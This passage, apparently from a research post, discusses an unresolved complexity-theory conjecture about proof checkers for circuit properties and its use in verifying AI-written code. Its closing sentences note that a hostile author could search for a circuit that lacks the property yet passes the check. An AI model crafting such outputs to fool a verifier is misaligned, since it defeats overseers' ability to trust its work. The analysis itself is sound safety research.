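Nobody has refuted the conjecture, and no proof of it seems to have appeared. A refutation would be a major achievement because it would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. If NP equaled coNP, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, and an ordinary proof checker would meet both conditions, so the conjecture would hold.

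Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that suitable advice exists, and finding that advice could be infeasible. An AI that designed a circuit might know why the circuit behaves as it does, but training can produce a network whose workings nobody can explain, including the network itself. The second condition is also weaker than a reviewer of AI-written code would want, because it limits only how often the checker accepts random circuits. A hostile author could search for a circuit that lacks the property but still passes the check.
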